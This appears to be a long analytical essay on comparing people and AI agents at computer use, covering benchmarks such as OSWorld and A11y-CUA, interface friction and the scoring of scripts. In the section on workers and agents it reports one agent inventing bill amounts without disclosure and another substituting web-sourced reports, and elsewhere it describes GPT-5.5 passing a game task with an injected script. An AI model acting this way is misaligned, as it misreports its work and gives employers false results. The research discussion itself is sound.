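Bulut found some support for log-odds by predicting the scores of 36 pairings of AI model and harness that weren't used to fit the statistical model. When effects were added up in percentage points, the predictions were off by 13.7 points on average, compared with 7.4 when they were added up in log-odds. But averaging the same AI model's other runs gave predictions that were off by 7.2 points, so knowing the harness did little to improve the prediction.

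Ceiling effects also complicate a finding in *Harness-Bench* (2026), where the scores of models with higher averages varied less across seven harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Stronger models may cope better with a poor harness, or they may have less room to improve. Percentage points suit an employer who wants to know how many more tasks will get done. Log-odds are better for testing whether an interface helps two solvers equally when they start from different levels.

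### What would make the comparison fair?

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines, like comparisons between species, need to allow for their different constraints. He suggests three ways to do this, each using a different pair of scores from the table.

An experimenter can give machines human limits. Image-recognition networks can mistake a cat for a dog after slight changes to the image that people don't notice. When researchers first passed the images through a model of the human eye, the changes needed to cause this mistake also made the cat look doglike to people. The equivalent for computer use is to keep the agent on the GUI and compare 70% with 72%.

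An experimenter can also put people under the machine's constraints. For example, neural networks labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre, but people tended to choose the same labels when they had to pick from a short list of the networks' labels. Giving people the API similarly makes them work under the agent's constraints. The agent's score of 85% is then compared with 60% for people, or 90% if they are programmers.

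Firestone's remaining suggestion is to fit the task to each species, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. The agent and the people would then each use whichever interface suits them best. For ordinary users, this gives the headline comparison of 85% for the agent against 72% for the users, which is fair if the GUI is their best interface. The GUI isn't the best interface for the programmers, so the fair comparison for them would be 85% against 90%. This method shows who does better with suitable tools, but it doesn't explain why they do better.

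The choice of tasks can also favour one side. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn about a "human reference point" in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. OSWorld takes its tasks from tutorials and help forums, and a benchmark built from the jobs that programmers automate would probably have quite different tasks.

A performance gap can remain after these allowances, as it did for the chimpanzee. Firestone describes nine networks that learned many visual rules but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Neither limits on what they could see nor limits on the answers they could give explained the failure. Those networks are long out of date, but a gap that remains after such checks is much better evidence of a difference in ability than a raw score is.

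Millière and Rathkopf suggest allowing for a task demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. They call such demands auxiliary. They apply this test to a dispute over puzzles in which language models had to continue a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet. The models did badly, and some researchers concluded that they couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without running code.

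By this test, accurate clicking is auxiliary in a study of understanding spreadsheets but part of the ability in a study of operating office software. Two researchers could therefore agree on the facts and still split the same gap differently, because they are measuring different things.

### Is using an interface part of intelligence?

Some critics would reject the separation altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model. They describe a "harness-use capability", which includes forming valid actions, using feedback, recovering from mistakes and knowing when to stop. They want developers to train and test it as an ability that carries over from one interface to another. On this view, an agent that can't cope with an unfamiliar menu lacks a real skill, and so do the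 people who scored 60% with the API.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't apply to every obstacle. If an API has no command for changing a slide's orientation, no solver can change it through that API, however adaptable the solver is. Other obstacles disappear after a page of instructions or an hour's practice, which suggests that the solver was unfamiliar with the interface but could learn it easily. The objection is strongest when the difficulty persists after practice and recurs across new interfaces.

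An experimenter can measure that kind of adaptability by testing each solver on many interfaces and reporting both the average and the spread of its scores. The average is necessary because a solver that fails on every interface also has no spread.

Allowances for the interface can also go too far. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* recounts Macphail's claim that the contextual variables Bitterman worried about largely explain the differences between vertebrate species on tests of intelligence. Anyone determined to defend that view could attribute each failure to another contextual variable. The opposite mistake is to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, an agent that misses 2% of its clicks may look clumsy if nobody has measured how often people misclick.

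Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a different criticism. They argue that a benchmark score is well defined only for the whole agent, model and harness together. Their argument rules out measuring skill independently of any interface, but the table needs only the difference between two named interfaces.

### What a report has to state

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison: one in which every model runs in the same disclosed harness, and one that varies models and harnesses together and reports the interaction. For people and agents, a reader who wants to split the gap would need to know:

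- all four scores, or which of them nobody measured;
- who the people were and how well they knew each interface, along with the details missing from the OSWorld baseline, such as pay, time limits and whether people could write scripts. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, stresses that its averages describe paid internet workers at a particular rate of pay;
- the agent's model, harness, observations, tools, step limit and number of attempts per task;
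- the accounts and permissions on each side;
- whether the tasks and verifiers were identical, and how many tasks were impossible through one of the interfaces;
- how often the experimenter repeated each combination, with a margin of error for the interaction as well as for each score. With 369 tasks in each cell, as in OSWorld, and independent results, the margin on the invented 27-point interaction would be about 9 points either way. The programmers' interaction was only −3 points, and a test of that size couldn't tell it from zero.

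## How much does the interface cost people?

An awkward interface sometimes makes a person fail, but often it only slows them down, which pass-or-fail scores don't measure. The students who set OSWorld's human baseline took a median of 112 seconds per task. Psychologists have studied the physical part of such work since the 1950s and can predict quite well how long it takes, but the rest of the time is much harder to attribute.

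### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, used the example of a bath to explain why machines are hard to use. The bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the plumbing provides one tap for hot water and one for cold. To make the water hotter without changing the flow, the bather has to turn both taps at once. Norman calls the distance between a person's goal and the actions a machine accepts the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the machine shows and the person's judgement of whether they have reached the goal. Norman's refrigerator had a wide gulf of evaluation because its two controls affected each other and he had to wait 24 hours to see the result of a change, by which time he might have forgotten what he had done.

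Software has both gulfs. The person who looked for a slide's orientation under "Layout" couldn't cross the gulf of execution. A blind person who presses a shortcut and then waits for the screen reader to announce which window is active is crossing the gulf of evaluation.

Norman points out that either the designer or the user can bridge a gulf. A designer can fit a single tap that controls temperature directly, or the bather can learn how the hot and cold taps combine. This makes it hard to divide a person's lost time between interface and skill, because either a redesign or practice might save the same minute.

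The size of the gulfs also depends on the task. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, imagined a statistics program in which a user could draw a circle around a cluster of points on a graph and analyse those points separately. Circling points would be an excellent way to separate two visible clusters, but a clumsy way to pick out every tenth row of a table, which a typed command could do at once. A program's friction therefore varies with both the task and the user.

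### Moving the pointer

Pointing at things is the best understood part of using a computer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found that the time needed to hit a target depends on its distance and its width. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, recommends this version of the formula:

*MT* = *a* + *b* × log₂(*A*/*W* + 1)

*MT* is the average movement time, *A* the distance to the target and *W* its width. The constants *a* and *b* come from measurements of particular people using a particular device. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. A button 20 pixels wide and 620 pixels away has a difficulty of 5 bits, and doubling its width reduces this to about 4.

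In one of Fitts's experiments, 16 people tapped back and forth between two plates with a light stylus. They averaged 180 milliseconds per tap when the plates were two inches wide and two inches apart, and 731 milliseconds when they were a quarter of an inch wide and 16 inches apart. These conditions are six bits apart on Fitts's original scale of difficulty, so each additional bit added roughly 90 milliseconds per tap. The constants for a mouse are different, but button size still accounts for only a small part of the time a two-minute task takes.

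Fitts's law applies only when the person already knows where the target is. It also allows for occasional misses. Fitts's participants, working at full speed, missed 2.8% to 3.7% of their taps on the narrowest plates, so an agent that misclicks on 3% of small buttons is about as accurate as they were.

### Adding up the steps of a task

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell extended this approach to whole tasks in 1980 with the Keystroke-Level Model. An analyst lists every physical action a task requires, adds pauses for thought, and sums the standard times. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, gives these values:

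| Operator | What the person does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key | 0.28 s for a typical user (range 0.12–1.2 s) |
| P | Points with the mouse | 1.1 s (usually 0.8–1.5 s) |
| B | Presses or releases a mouse button | 0.1 s |
| H | Moves a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 s |
| M | Pauses for routine thinking or looking | 1.2 s |
| W | Waits for the computer | Depends on the system |

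Some analysts allow 1.35 seconds for the thinking pause, as in *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, a summary adapted from a book by Jef Raskin. At that value, a single mouse step takes 2.65 seconds: 1.35 to think, 1.1 to point and 0.2 to click. A task with six such steps should take about 16 seconds. OSWorld's median time is seven times as long, enough for about 42 steps.

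The model works well for comparing two interfaces when the user and the task stay the same. Kieras considers a proposal to add a Delete command to a menu on the early Macintosh, where people deleted a file by dragging it to a trash can icon. Counting only the physical actions, dragging takes 3.5 seconds and the menu takes 4.8. If a window covers the trash can, dragging takes 6.3 seconds, while the menu still takes 4.8 and a keyboard shortcut takes 2.66. Dragging therefore has less friction than the menu when the trash can is visible and more when it is covered, but the difference is under two seconds either way.

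Experience makes a larger difference. Kieras compares a new user and an experienced user dragging the same file to the same visible trash can. Both make the same movements, but the new user pauses seven times to find each thing and check that each action worked, while the experienced user pauses twice. His operator times add up to 11.9 seconds for the new user (he prints 12.6, apparently by mistake) and 5.9 seconds for the experienced user.

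### What fills the rest of the two minutes?

The OSWorld students had to read the instruction, work out what it required, wait for the software and correct their mistakes. They had never used the programs, so they also had to look for controls and learn what each one did. Their median time was 96 seconds longer than the 16-second estimate, presumably because of some mixture of these.

The Keystroke-Level Model can't show how much of the 96 seconds was friction, because it predicts how long a task takes someone who knows the method and makes no errors, and the students didn't fit that description. Kieras limits the model's thinking pause to routine acts such as remembering a file name, and excludes problem solving. Some of the students' extra time would have been the same with any interface, since reading the instruction takes as long whether they then use a menu or a command line. Time spent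 searching through menus is closer to friction, although practice would reduce it too.

Kieras had a partial remedy for when two interfaces require very different kinds of thinking. His example is setting the tab stops for a table of numbers, which takes trial and error by eye in a visual editor but arithmetic in a command language. He suggests pretending that the user has already worked out the positions and written them on a yellow pad, then timing only the actions needed to enter them. The analyst can separately measure how long people take to work out the positions.

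Researchers could run a test much like an oracle test on people by giving OSWorld's students a note with the right menu commands for each task and timing them again. The time saved would be the time they had spent finding out what to do. This would separate that time from the time spent reading and waiting, but it wouldn't show how much of it a better menu would have saved.

### Sighted and blind people on the same tasks

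The A11y-CUA study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recorded people at work in much more detail. Its 60 Windows tasks, fifteen of them from OSWorld, included making a chart in Excel and adding a frying pan to a shopping cart. Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people took part. They earned $30 an hour, could look things up on the web, and had about eight minutes per task. The researchers checked beforehand that every task was possible with a mouse and with a keyboard alone, so no one failed because the interface lacked a necessary command.

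The sighted participants had used computers for 20 years on average and almost never failed, but they still took 92 seconds per task. They clicked about 19 times, pressed 21 keys and scrolled 13 or 14 times. By the standard operator times, the clicks and key presses account for about 31 seconds. A thinking pause before every click would add another 26 seconds. Even this generous estimate leaves more than a third of the time for scrolling, reading, waiting and anything else the model omits. So the long times on OSWorld can't be entirely due to the students' inexperience.

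The choice of method often mattered less than one would expect from the operators. Two sighted participants each took 26 seconds to move a file to another folder by dragging it. Another took 21 seconds using menus, although dragging needs fewer movements.

The blind and low-vision participants took 2.3 times as long as the sighted ones because they needed more actions per task, 179 compared with 73. They worked slightly faster, at 0.85 actions per second compared with 0.79. About 72% of their keystrokes were arrow keys or Tab, which move from one item on the screen to the next.

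The blind and low-vision group passed 94% of the system tasks, such as closing a frozen program, but only 66% of the workflow tasks, most of which involved several programs. Switching programs often reset participants' position on the screen, so they had to find their place again. The screen-recording task that all eight participants failed accounts for about a quarter of the group's workflow failures.

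### Where the extra effort went

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a closer analysis of these recordings, *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They introduced a labelling system called MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing) and applied it to 30 of the 60 tasks. MAP describes each recording at four levels. From lowest to highest, these are the physical action, such as a key press; its function, such as moving to a button or selecting it; the method, such as editing a paragraph; and the goal, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF.

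The difference between the groups was almost entirely in navigation:

| Function | Actions each time, sighted | Actions each time, blind and low-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating to something | 1.30 | 9.72 |
| Selecting it | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Typing | 6.26 | 5.80 |

This is fairly strong evidence that the interface caused most of the extra work. A sighted person can look past twenty irrelevant items and point at the one they want, while a screen reader user may have to step through them. If the groups had differed mainly in understanding, the difference would probably have appeared in more than one function.

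Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues scored how similar two people's recurring patterns were, on a scale up to 100. For methods, pairs of one sighted and one blind participant averaged 72.5, about the same as pairs of blind participants (71.4) and slightly below pairs of sighted participants (76.8). The two groups mostly went about the tasks in the same way but differed in how many actions each part took.

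The similarity in methods is weaker evidence than it looks from these numbers. MAP has only 14 labels for methods, and one of them, "open", covers 38% of what the sighted participants did. Such broad labels make any two people doing the same task look alike. A language model assigned the labels, which matched a human annotator's on about 80% of actions. In 7 of the 30 tasks, the groups were less similar in their methods than in their physical actions.

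Some awkward designs slowed both sighted and blind users. One task was to apply PowerPoint's "Gallery" theme, which users had to find by moving through a horizontal strip of pictures because they couldn't select it by name. Many users in each group needed far more actions than the most efficient person in their group.

### What the agent did under the same conditions

The main agent in the A11y-CUA study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long overtaken, so its scores are useful mainly for showing how much an agent's performance can change with the interface. Its success rate almost halved when it had to use the keyboard without a mouse, even though the researchers allowed it 100 steps in that condition and only 50 with the mouse. The success rate of an agent built on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 20% to zero.

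The researchers call the keyboard condition a screen-reader condition, which is somewhat misleading. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its speech. The agent lost only the mouse, which made acting harder, and it still received ordinary screenshots. Most of the blind participants had to work without seeing the screen as well.

Without the mouse, the agent passed 9 of 12 system tasks but only 1 of 12 media tasks. It often lost track of which window was active, and kept sending commands to the wrong program after a dialog box appeared. The blind participants routinely checked which window was active before acting. The agent's failure seems to be partly friction and partly skill, since either using the mouse or checking more carefully would have prevented it.

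The agent also sometimes completed all the intermediate steps but left out the last one, such as clicking "Save" or "Apply". This failure is harder to blame on the interface because it occurred in every condition. Blind participants looked for confirmation that a change had taken effect, and sometimes repeated an action to make sure. These checks prevented mistakes but accounted for part of their extra time.

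The 28.3% score for the magnified screen is doubtful, because the same study reports that the agent passed only one web task and one workflow task, which would be 2 of 60, or about 3%.

The MAP analysis suggests that agents resembled people more in their methods than in their physical actions. The agent with a mouse scored 42.8 for similarity to the sighted participants in its physical actions and 73.5 in its methods. Its final goal matched that of most people in 97% of its recordings, compared with 77% for the keyboard-only agent. The 77% figure is far above the keyboard-only agent's success rate, so that agent seems to have had the right goal more often than it achieved it, although the success rate covers all 60 tasks.

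Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also report that agents left out much of what people do along the way, such as looking for help, correcting mistakes and closing extra windows. They counted 45 different goals in the mouse agent's recordings and 86 in the sighted participants'. But they compared one agent with eight people, who together would produce more variety even if each behaved just like the agent. Goals per recording is a fairer measure, and the difference there was smaller, at 1.17 for the keyboard-only agent and about 1.5 for people.

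In a seemingly direct comparison of friction, the screen-reader condition multiplied the number of actions by 2.9 for people and 3.0 for agents. This close match may be a coincidence of the 30 tasks and the way MAP counts actions. Across all 60 tasks, the counts in the original study give a factor of about 2.5 for people and 2.0 for the agent.

### How far do these data fill the four cells?

The A11y-CUA results can be arranged like the two-by-two table needed to split a performance gap:

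| | Mouse and keyboard | Keyboard only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.2% in 92 s (sighted) | About 85% in 211 s (blind and low-vision, mostly with screen readers) |
| Agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 78.3% in 325 s | 41.7% in 651 s (with screenshots) |

These data can't show whether relying on the keyboard instead of the mouse is a greater handicap for people or for this agent, because the answer depends on the scale. The agent's success rate drops by 37 percentage points and people's by 14, an interaction of about 22 points. In odds, the drop is larger for people. Their odds of success fall from 119 to 1 in the sighted group to about 6 to 1 in the blind and low-vision group, a factor of 21, while the agent's odds fall by a factor of 5. The two scales disagree because the sighted participants succeeded on nearly every attempt. Their odds are also uncertain, because they depend on only four failures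 in 480 attempts.

The cells don't match well enough to separate the effect of the interface from that of cognitive skill. In the right-hand column, the agent and most of the people used different interfaces, because the agent could see the screen and they could not. In the top row, the people differ from cell to cell.

The two groups had similar average ages, 33 and 31, and both had about two decades of computer experience. Other differences could have affected the results. All the blind and low-vision participants controlled the researchers' laptop remotely, while five of the eight sighted participants sat in front of it. The researchers found that the remote connection made no meaningful difference. However, two of the blind and low-vision participants tried to use personal shortcuts that didn't work on that laptop, which caused errors or extra steps.

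Knowledge of shortcuts also varied a lot within the group. Three screen reader users converted a spreadsheet file to another format, using the same program and the same kind of interface. One pressed F12 to open the "Save As" window directly and needed 42 actions. Another opened the File menu with a shortcut and needed 70. The third moved through the menu item by item and needed 100, more than twice as many as the first. This gap reflects what each person knew, and it is nearly as large as the average difference between the sighted and blind groups.

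The difference between the groups may understate how much switching interfaces would hurt any one person's performance, because the blind and low-vision participants had used screen readers for 14 years on average. A sighted person who suddenly had to work without a mouse or a view of the screen would probably do far worse than they did. The agent was closer to that sighted person's position, because it was told to use only keystrokes and had no time to practise.

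Both columns of the table are also ways of operating a GUI, so people's success with an API or command line is still missing.

A better experiment would give the same people both interfaces, in random order, and let them practice on each until their scores stopped improving. The drop in scores on the first day would show the effect of an unfamiliar interface, and the drop that remained after practice would be a much better estimate of the friction in the interface itself.

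## Do agents and people do the same work to reach the same result?

An agent and a person can pass the same task by doing different work, because most computer-use benchmarks grade only the final state of the machine. One OSWorld task is to install an extension in the code editor VS Code from a file on the disk. A person would probably open the extensions panel, look for the right menu and browse to the file. An agent can type a single command that names the file. Using the menus requires some exploration of an unfamiliar program, while typing the command requires knowing it, but both methods install the extension and get the same score.

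Benchmark designers have good reason to grade this way, because there are usually more acceptable routes than they can list. While repairing OSWorld, XLANG Lab found that the instruction for a task about joining two tables didn't say what to do with the header rows, and decided to give full marks for any valid way of joining them. In other tasks, the maintainers narrowed the choice by adding conditions, such as using only GIMP's built-in features. So even within one benchmark, solvers have more freedom on some tasks than on others.

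### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

Epoch AI estimated how much this freedom matters by reviewing 361 OSWorld tasks, the set without Google Drive. One author inspected and classified every task, another gave a second opinion on a random sample, and most of the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The percentages describe what a solver could do, and Epoch AI didn't count how often agents actually did it.

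A terminal alone is enough for 15% of the tasks, roughly 54. In some of these, the user asks for the command line, for instance to force a frozen word processor to quit. In others, such as the VS Code extension task, the terminal is just one option. Scripts can replace much of the GUI work in a further 30%, about 108 tasks. Spreadsheets are the clearest case, because ready-made Python packages can edit the files. In the remaining 55%, scripts save little of the GUI work.

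Given these shares, scripts can explain only part of the best scores. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed every task in the scriptable 45%, it would still have needed to pass about three-quarters of the rest to reach its 86.0%. A few of those other tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by declining. Newer agents may also have found scripts that Epoch AI didn't think of. Still, the leading agents can almost certainly operate a GUI well. Claude Sonnet 4's 43.9% in July 2025 was much weaker evidence of GUI skill, because it could have come mostly from the scriptable tasks.

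On many tasks the hardest part was working out what the instruction meant. In one, the instruction was to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes belong to a group, so it's unclear which is "first". One of Epoch AI's authors thought the task hopelessly ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that it meant aligning the text in the top box.

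Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of OSWorld tasks, because the student testers passed 72%. That doesn't follow, since a student can pass an ambiguous task by guessing the intended meaning. Epoch AI also noticed that the more someone knew about how people normally prepare slides, images or code, the less often they found an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. Guessing well is therefore a skill, and OSWorld's testers may have lacked it because they were new to the software. But it has little to do with operating a computer, and dividing the performance gap into interface friction and cognitive skill would count it as skill whichever interface the solver used.

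About 10% of the tasks, roughly 36, had serious errors even after the repairs of July 2025. In one task, the agent must find a median price, but the stored answer is 24.93 and Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent must search for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, and the verifier also requires both times to be noon, which isn't in the instruction. Other checks are too loose. When the task is to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, the verifier would accept 10%, which is unreadable. If such faults remain, differences between agents that score around 90% are hard to interpret, because they may depend on which faulty tasks each agent happened to pass.

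### How two models worked through OSWorld 2.0

Epoch AI's review shows where scripts could replace the GUI. The designers of *OSWorld 2.0* meant it to test mainly GUI operation, but in the recorded runs GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs or direct file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the GUI.

The paper's appendix classifies whole tasks by their main method, which gives somewhat different figures:

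| Share of 108 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly code, API or files | 71% | 14% |
| Mainly GUI | 5% | 27% |
| A deliberate mix | 20% | 47% |
| Mostly searching and retrying | 3% | 12% |
| Trouble reading or locating things on the screen | 20% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels from summaries of the runs, and people then checked them. Each model had only one run, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the difference in style is too large to be explained by labelling errors.

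Both models had an average partial score of 49.5% in these runs. GPT-5.5 had trouble with the screen on fewer than half as many tasks as the other model, but it also used the screen much less, so this doesn't show that it sees better. The equal scores are almost useless for judging how well each model operates a GUI.

Editing a file directly can break a structure that the application would normally maintain. In one task, an accountant needs a purchase-order spreadsheet filled in according to rules that a manager posts in a team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML, the underlying text that a spreadsheet program reads and writes, and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. A person typing into the spreadsheet would probably have seen that the row was already in use. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but also failed, because it lost track of information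 and missed an approval for one of the purchases.

Another task was to follow a video tutorial on Morph, a slide effect that moves objects smoothly from one slide to the next. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the effects in the tutorial but produced finished pictures instead of slide objects, so a colleague who opened the file couldn't have moved or recoloured anything. Claude Opus 4.7 also ended up with pictures, even though it searched and edited by hand in the visible program.

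The verifier caught both of GPT-5.5's shortcuts because it checked the file's structure as well as its content. It was less demanding when the task was to reach a certain score in Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles. GPT-5.5 passed by inserting a script into the page that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. The task was meant to test whether an agent can keep up with a moving screen, so the benchmark labelled that ability "untested" in this run despite the passing score. GPT-5.5 showed that it could write a program to play the game, but not that it had the quick reactions a person would need to reach the same score by playing.

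### Workers and agents on the same jobs

Wang, Shao and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, directly compared how people and agents work. They hired three people with relevant experience for each of 16 tasks, such as analysing attendance records or designing a logo, and gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands. They recorded every action along with screenshots. Software then split each recording into steps, a language model labelled each step with its goal, and the researchers manually corrected the matching of steps between people and agents.

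People and agents shared 83% of their broad steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried out those steps differently. Agents used code 93.8% of the time, while people moved between tools such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma. At a finer level of detail, the agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who used code, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. MAP's recordings of Windows users showed a similar pattern, with agents closer to people in their methods than in their physical actions.

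The agents were much faster and cheaper. On tasks that both sides completed, they took 88.3% less time. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, but this figure means little because an agent can write a whole file in one action, while a person types it phrase by phrase. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents' success rates were also 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Counting failures reduces the saving considerably. If the $2.39 agent failed half its tasks and a person redid them at the usual price, the average cost would be about $15 per task, and someone would still have to identify the failed tasks.

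Some failures looked like finished work, which could make them difficult to detect. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for reports instead. A verifier that has the correct amounts will catch invented ones, but an office rarely has them in advance. How an agent did the work therefore matters even to an employer who values only the result.

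Grading by result can also undervalue people. Two-thirds of the workers who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did. Workers also took more care over fonts, colours and layout. Clients would probably pay for these extras, but a checking program scores only what its author thought to include.

The study covers only 16 tasks, which seems like weak support for its estimate that they represent 287 occupations. About a quarter of the workers' recordings involved AI tools, so the human data doesn't show only unaided work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap in quality is probably much smaller now. The preference for code may have lasted longer in some models than in others, judging by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a year later.

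### Should a script count as skill?

There is a good case for counting the choice to write a program as part of skill. A script that fills blank cells is faster than filling them by hand and doesn't skip rows, so it would be odd to call the manual method more skilful. The interface in Wang, Shao and colleagues' study also didn't force the difference in method. The workers were free to write programs and some did, so those who worked by hand either didn't know how or didn't think it worth the trouble.

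But the same study gives a reason to doubt that the agents were choosing well. They wrote programs even for logos, where they had no good way to judge how the result looked. An agent with good judgement about tools would switch when the task required it. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness with an explicit rule that the agent should use code when the result is stored in a file, and the GUI when an open application has to hold it. The rule is sensible and would have favoured code for the blank cells, but the developers wrote most of the harness's rules after watching agents fail. An agent that follows the rule deserves credit for the outcome, though part of the judgement came from the developers.

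Counting scripts as skill also changes what the test measures. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare interfaces, so they banned free programming in both conditions. Without the ban, models that program well could have avoided both interfaces, and the scores would have reflected coding ability.

Grading the steps as well as the result requires someone to decide which steps are necessary. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 long tasks into 2,814 subgoals that must be completed in order. This exposed behaviour that an end-state check would miss, such as a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. However, some subgoals assume a particular route, such as choosing an option from a menu, and a solver with a better route might never open the menu. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reduces this problem by removing checks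 on specific actions, such as clicking a certain button, and keeping checks on states, such as whether the right file is open. State checks can still penalise a script that edits the file without opening it in any application.

Whether to allow scripts depends on what the score is for. If an employer wants finished spreadsheets and would let an agent run code, the test should allow any method the employer permits and count a good script as skill. The verifier should then check that colleagues can still edit the file, and the fair human comparison is with workers using their own best tools. If the agent must work in a program that accepts only mouse and keyboard input, scripts make the score misleading, and a test like Zhou and colleagues' GUI condition is a much better guide.

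A researcher comparing the cognitive skill of people and agents has to let both use the same tools. The researcher can either limit the agent to the mouse and keyboard, with no scripts, or compare it with people who know Python and are allowed to use it.

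## How much changes when an agent gets an API or command line instead of a screen?

Giving an agent an API or a command line instead of a screen can double its success rate or cut it by more than half. The effect depends largely on command coverage, the share of a task's required changes that the commands can make. People at a screen rarely face this limit, because developers build the screen interface for them and usually include most of the program's functions in it.

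### An early test on websites

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Browsing*, ran three GPT-4o agents on WebArena, the benchmark built from working copies of websites. One browsed the pages by reading their accessibility trees and succeeded on 14.8% of tasks. Another wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs and succeeded on 29.2%. A hybrid agent, which could do either at each step, succeeded on 38.9%.

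One task was to count the changes a certain user had made to a project on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code. The browsing agent scrolled past other people's changes until it had used up its 15 steps, then answered zero. The API agent fetched the list and counted the matching names with three lines of code.

These scores are long out of date, but the differences between sites are still informative. An endpoint in the table is a single API function.

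| Site | Endpoints | API quality | Browsing | API | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | Fair | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit copy | 31 | Poor | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

The number of endpoints is a poor guide to coverage. The map's 53 endpoints covered most of its tasks, but the shop's 556 included no way to add an item to a wish list. The Reddit copy originally had only 18 endpoints and no way to vote on a post. Song and colleagues added 13 more, based on the real Reddit, and the API agent's score there rose from 9.4% to 18.9% with no change to the model.

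In a random sample of 100 tasks, the API agent completed 33. Another 50 were impossible with the APIs alone, and the agent failed the other 17 because it misunderstood the task or called an API incorrectly. It therefore completed 66% of the 50 tasks that were possible with the APIs.

Deleting a product's negative reviews was impossible through the API alone, because no endpoint dealt with reviews. The hybrid agent found the product through the API, then opened its page and deleted the reviews in the browser. Such combinations probably explain the hybrid's 51.9% success rate on the Reddit copy. The other two agents together solved at most 29.3% of the tasks there, the sum of their success rates.

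### 440 tasks by screen and by command

The API agent in that study could also write any Python code. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out in their matched benchmark of June 2026, which has 440 tasks across 18 desktop applications. They rewrote instructions that described menus and clicks to give only the desired result, and removed tasks that made sense through only one interface.

The screen agents saw screenshots, used a mouse and keyboard, and were not allowed to open a terminal. The command agents had to make every change with commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that packages applications as sets of commands. They were allowed to use the ordinary command line only to find those commands, run them and inspect the results. These rules were written in the agents' prompts, so keeping the two methods separate depended on the agents obeying them.

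The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks and took 456 seconds on average. The best command agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2% in 188 seconds. The gap in pass rates was larger when the same model used both interfaces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 49.1% with the screen and 25.2% with commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% with the screen and 24.3% with commands.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the commands left out. They had GPT-5.5 compare the verifiers' code with the commands' code and judge whether a command could reliably produce the state the verifier checks for at each checkpoint. Only 37.6% of the checkpoints qualified. GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands for the rest and tested them against the verifiers until every checkpoint qualified. With the repaired and added commands, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks.

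The 37.6% counts checkpoints, and a command that worked only in some cases didn't qualify. A command that many tasks need also counts no more than one that hardly any task needs. The share of tasks that were possible must have been higher, since GPT-5.5 had passed 48.2% of tasks with the original commands.

The 69.3% is an upper bound because the repair used the verifiers. Someone writing commands for a real program doesn't know exactly which changes users will ask for or how anyone will check them.

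The results varied a great deal with the kind of work. The numbers of tasks below are worked out from the reported percentages.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 17 | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 49 | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 20 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
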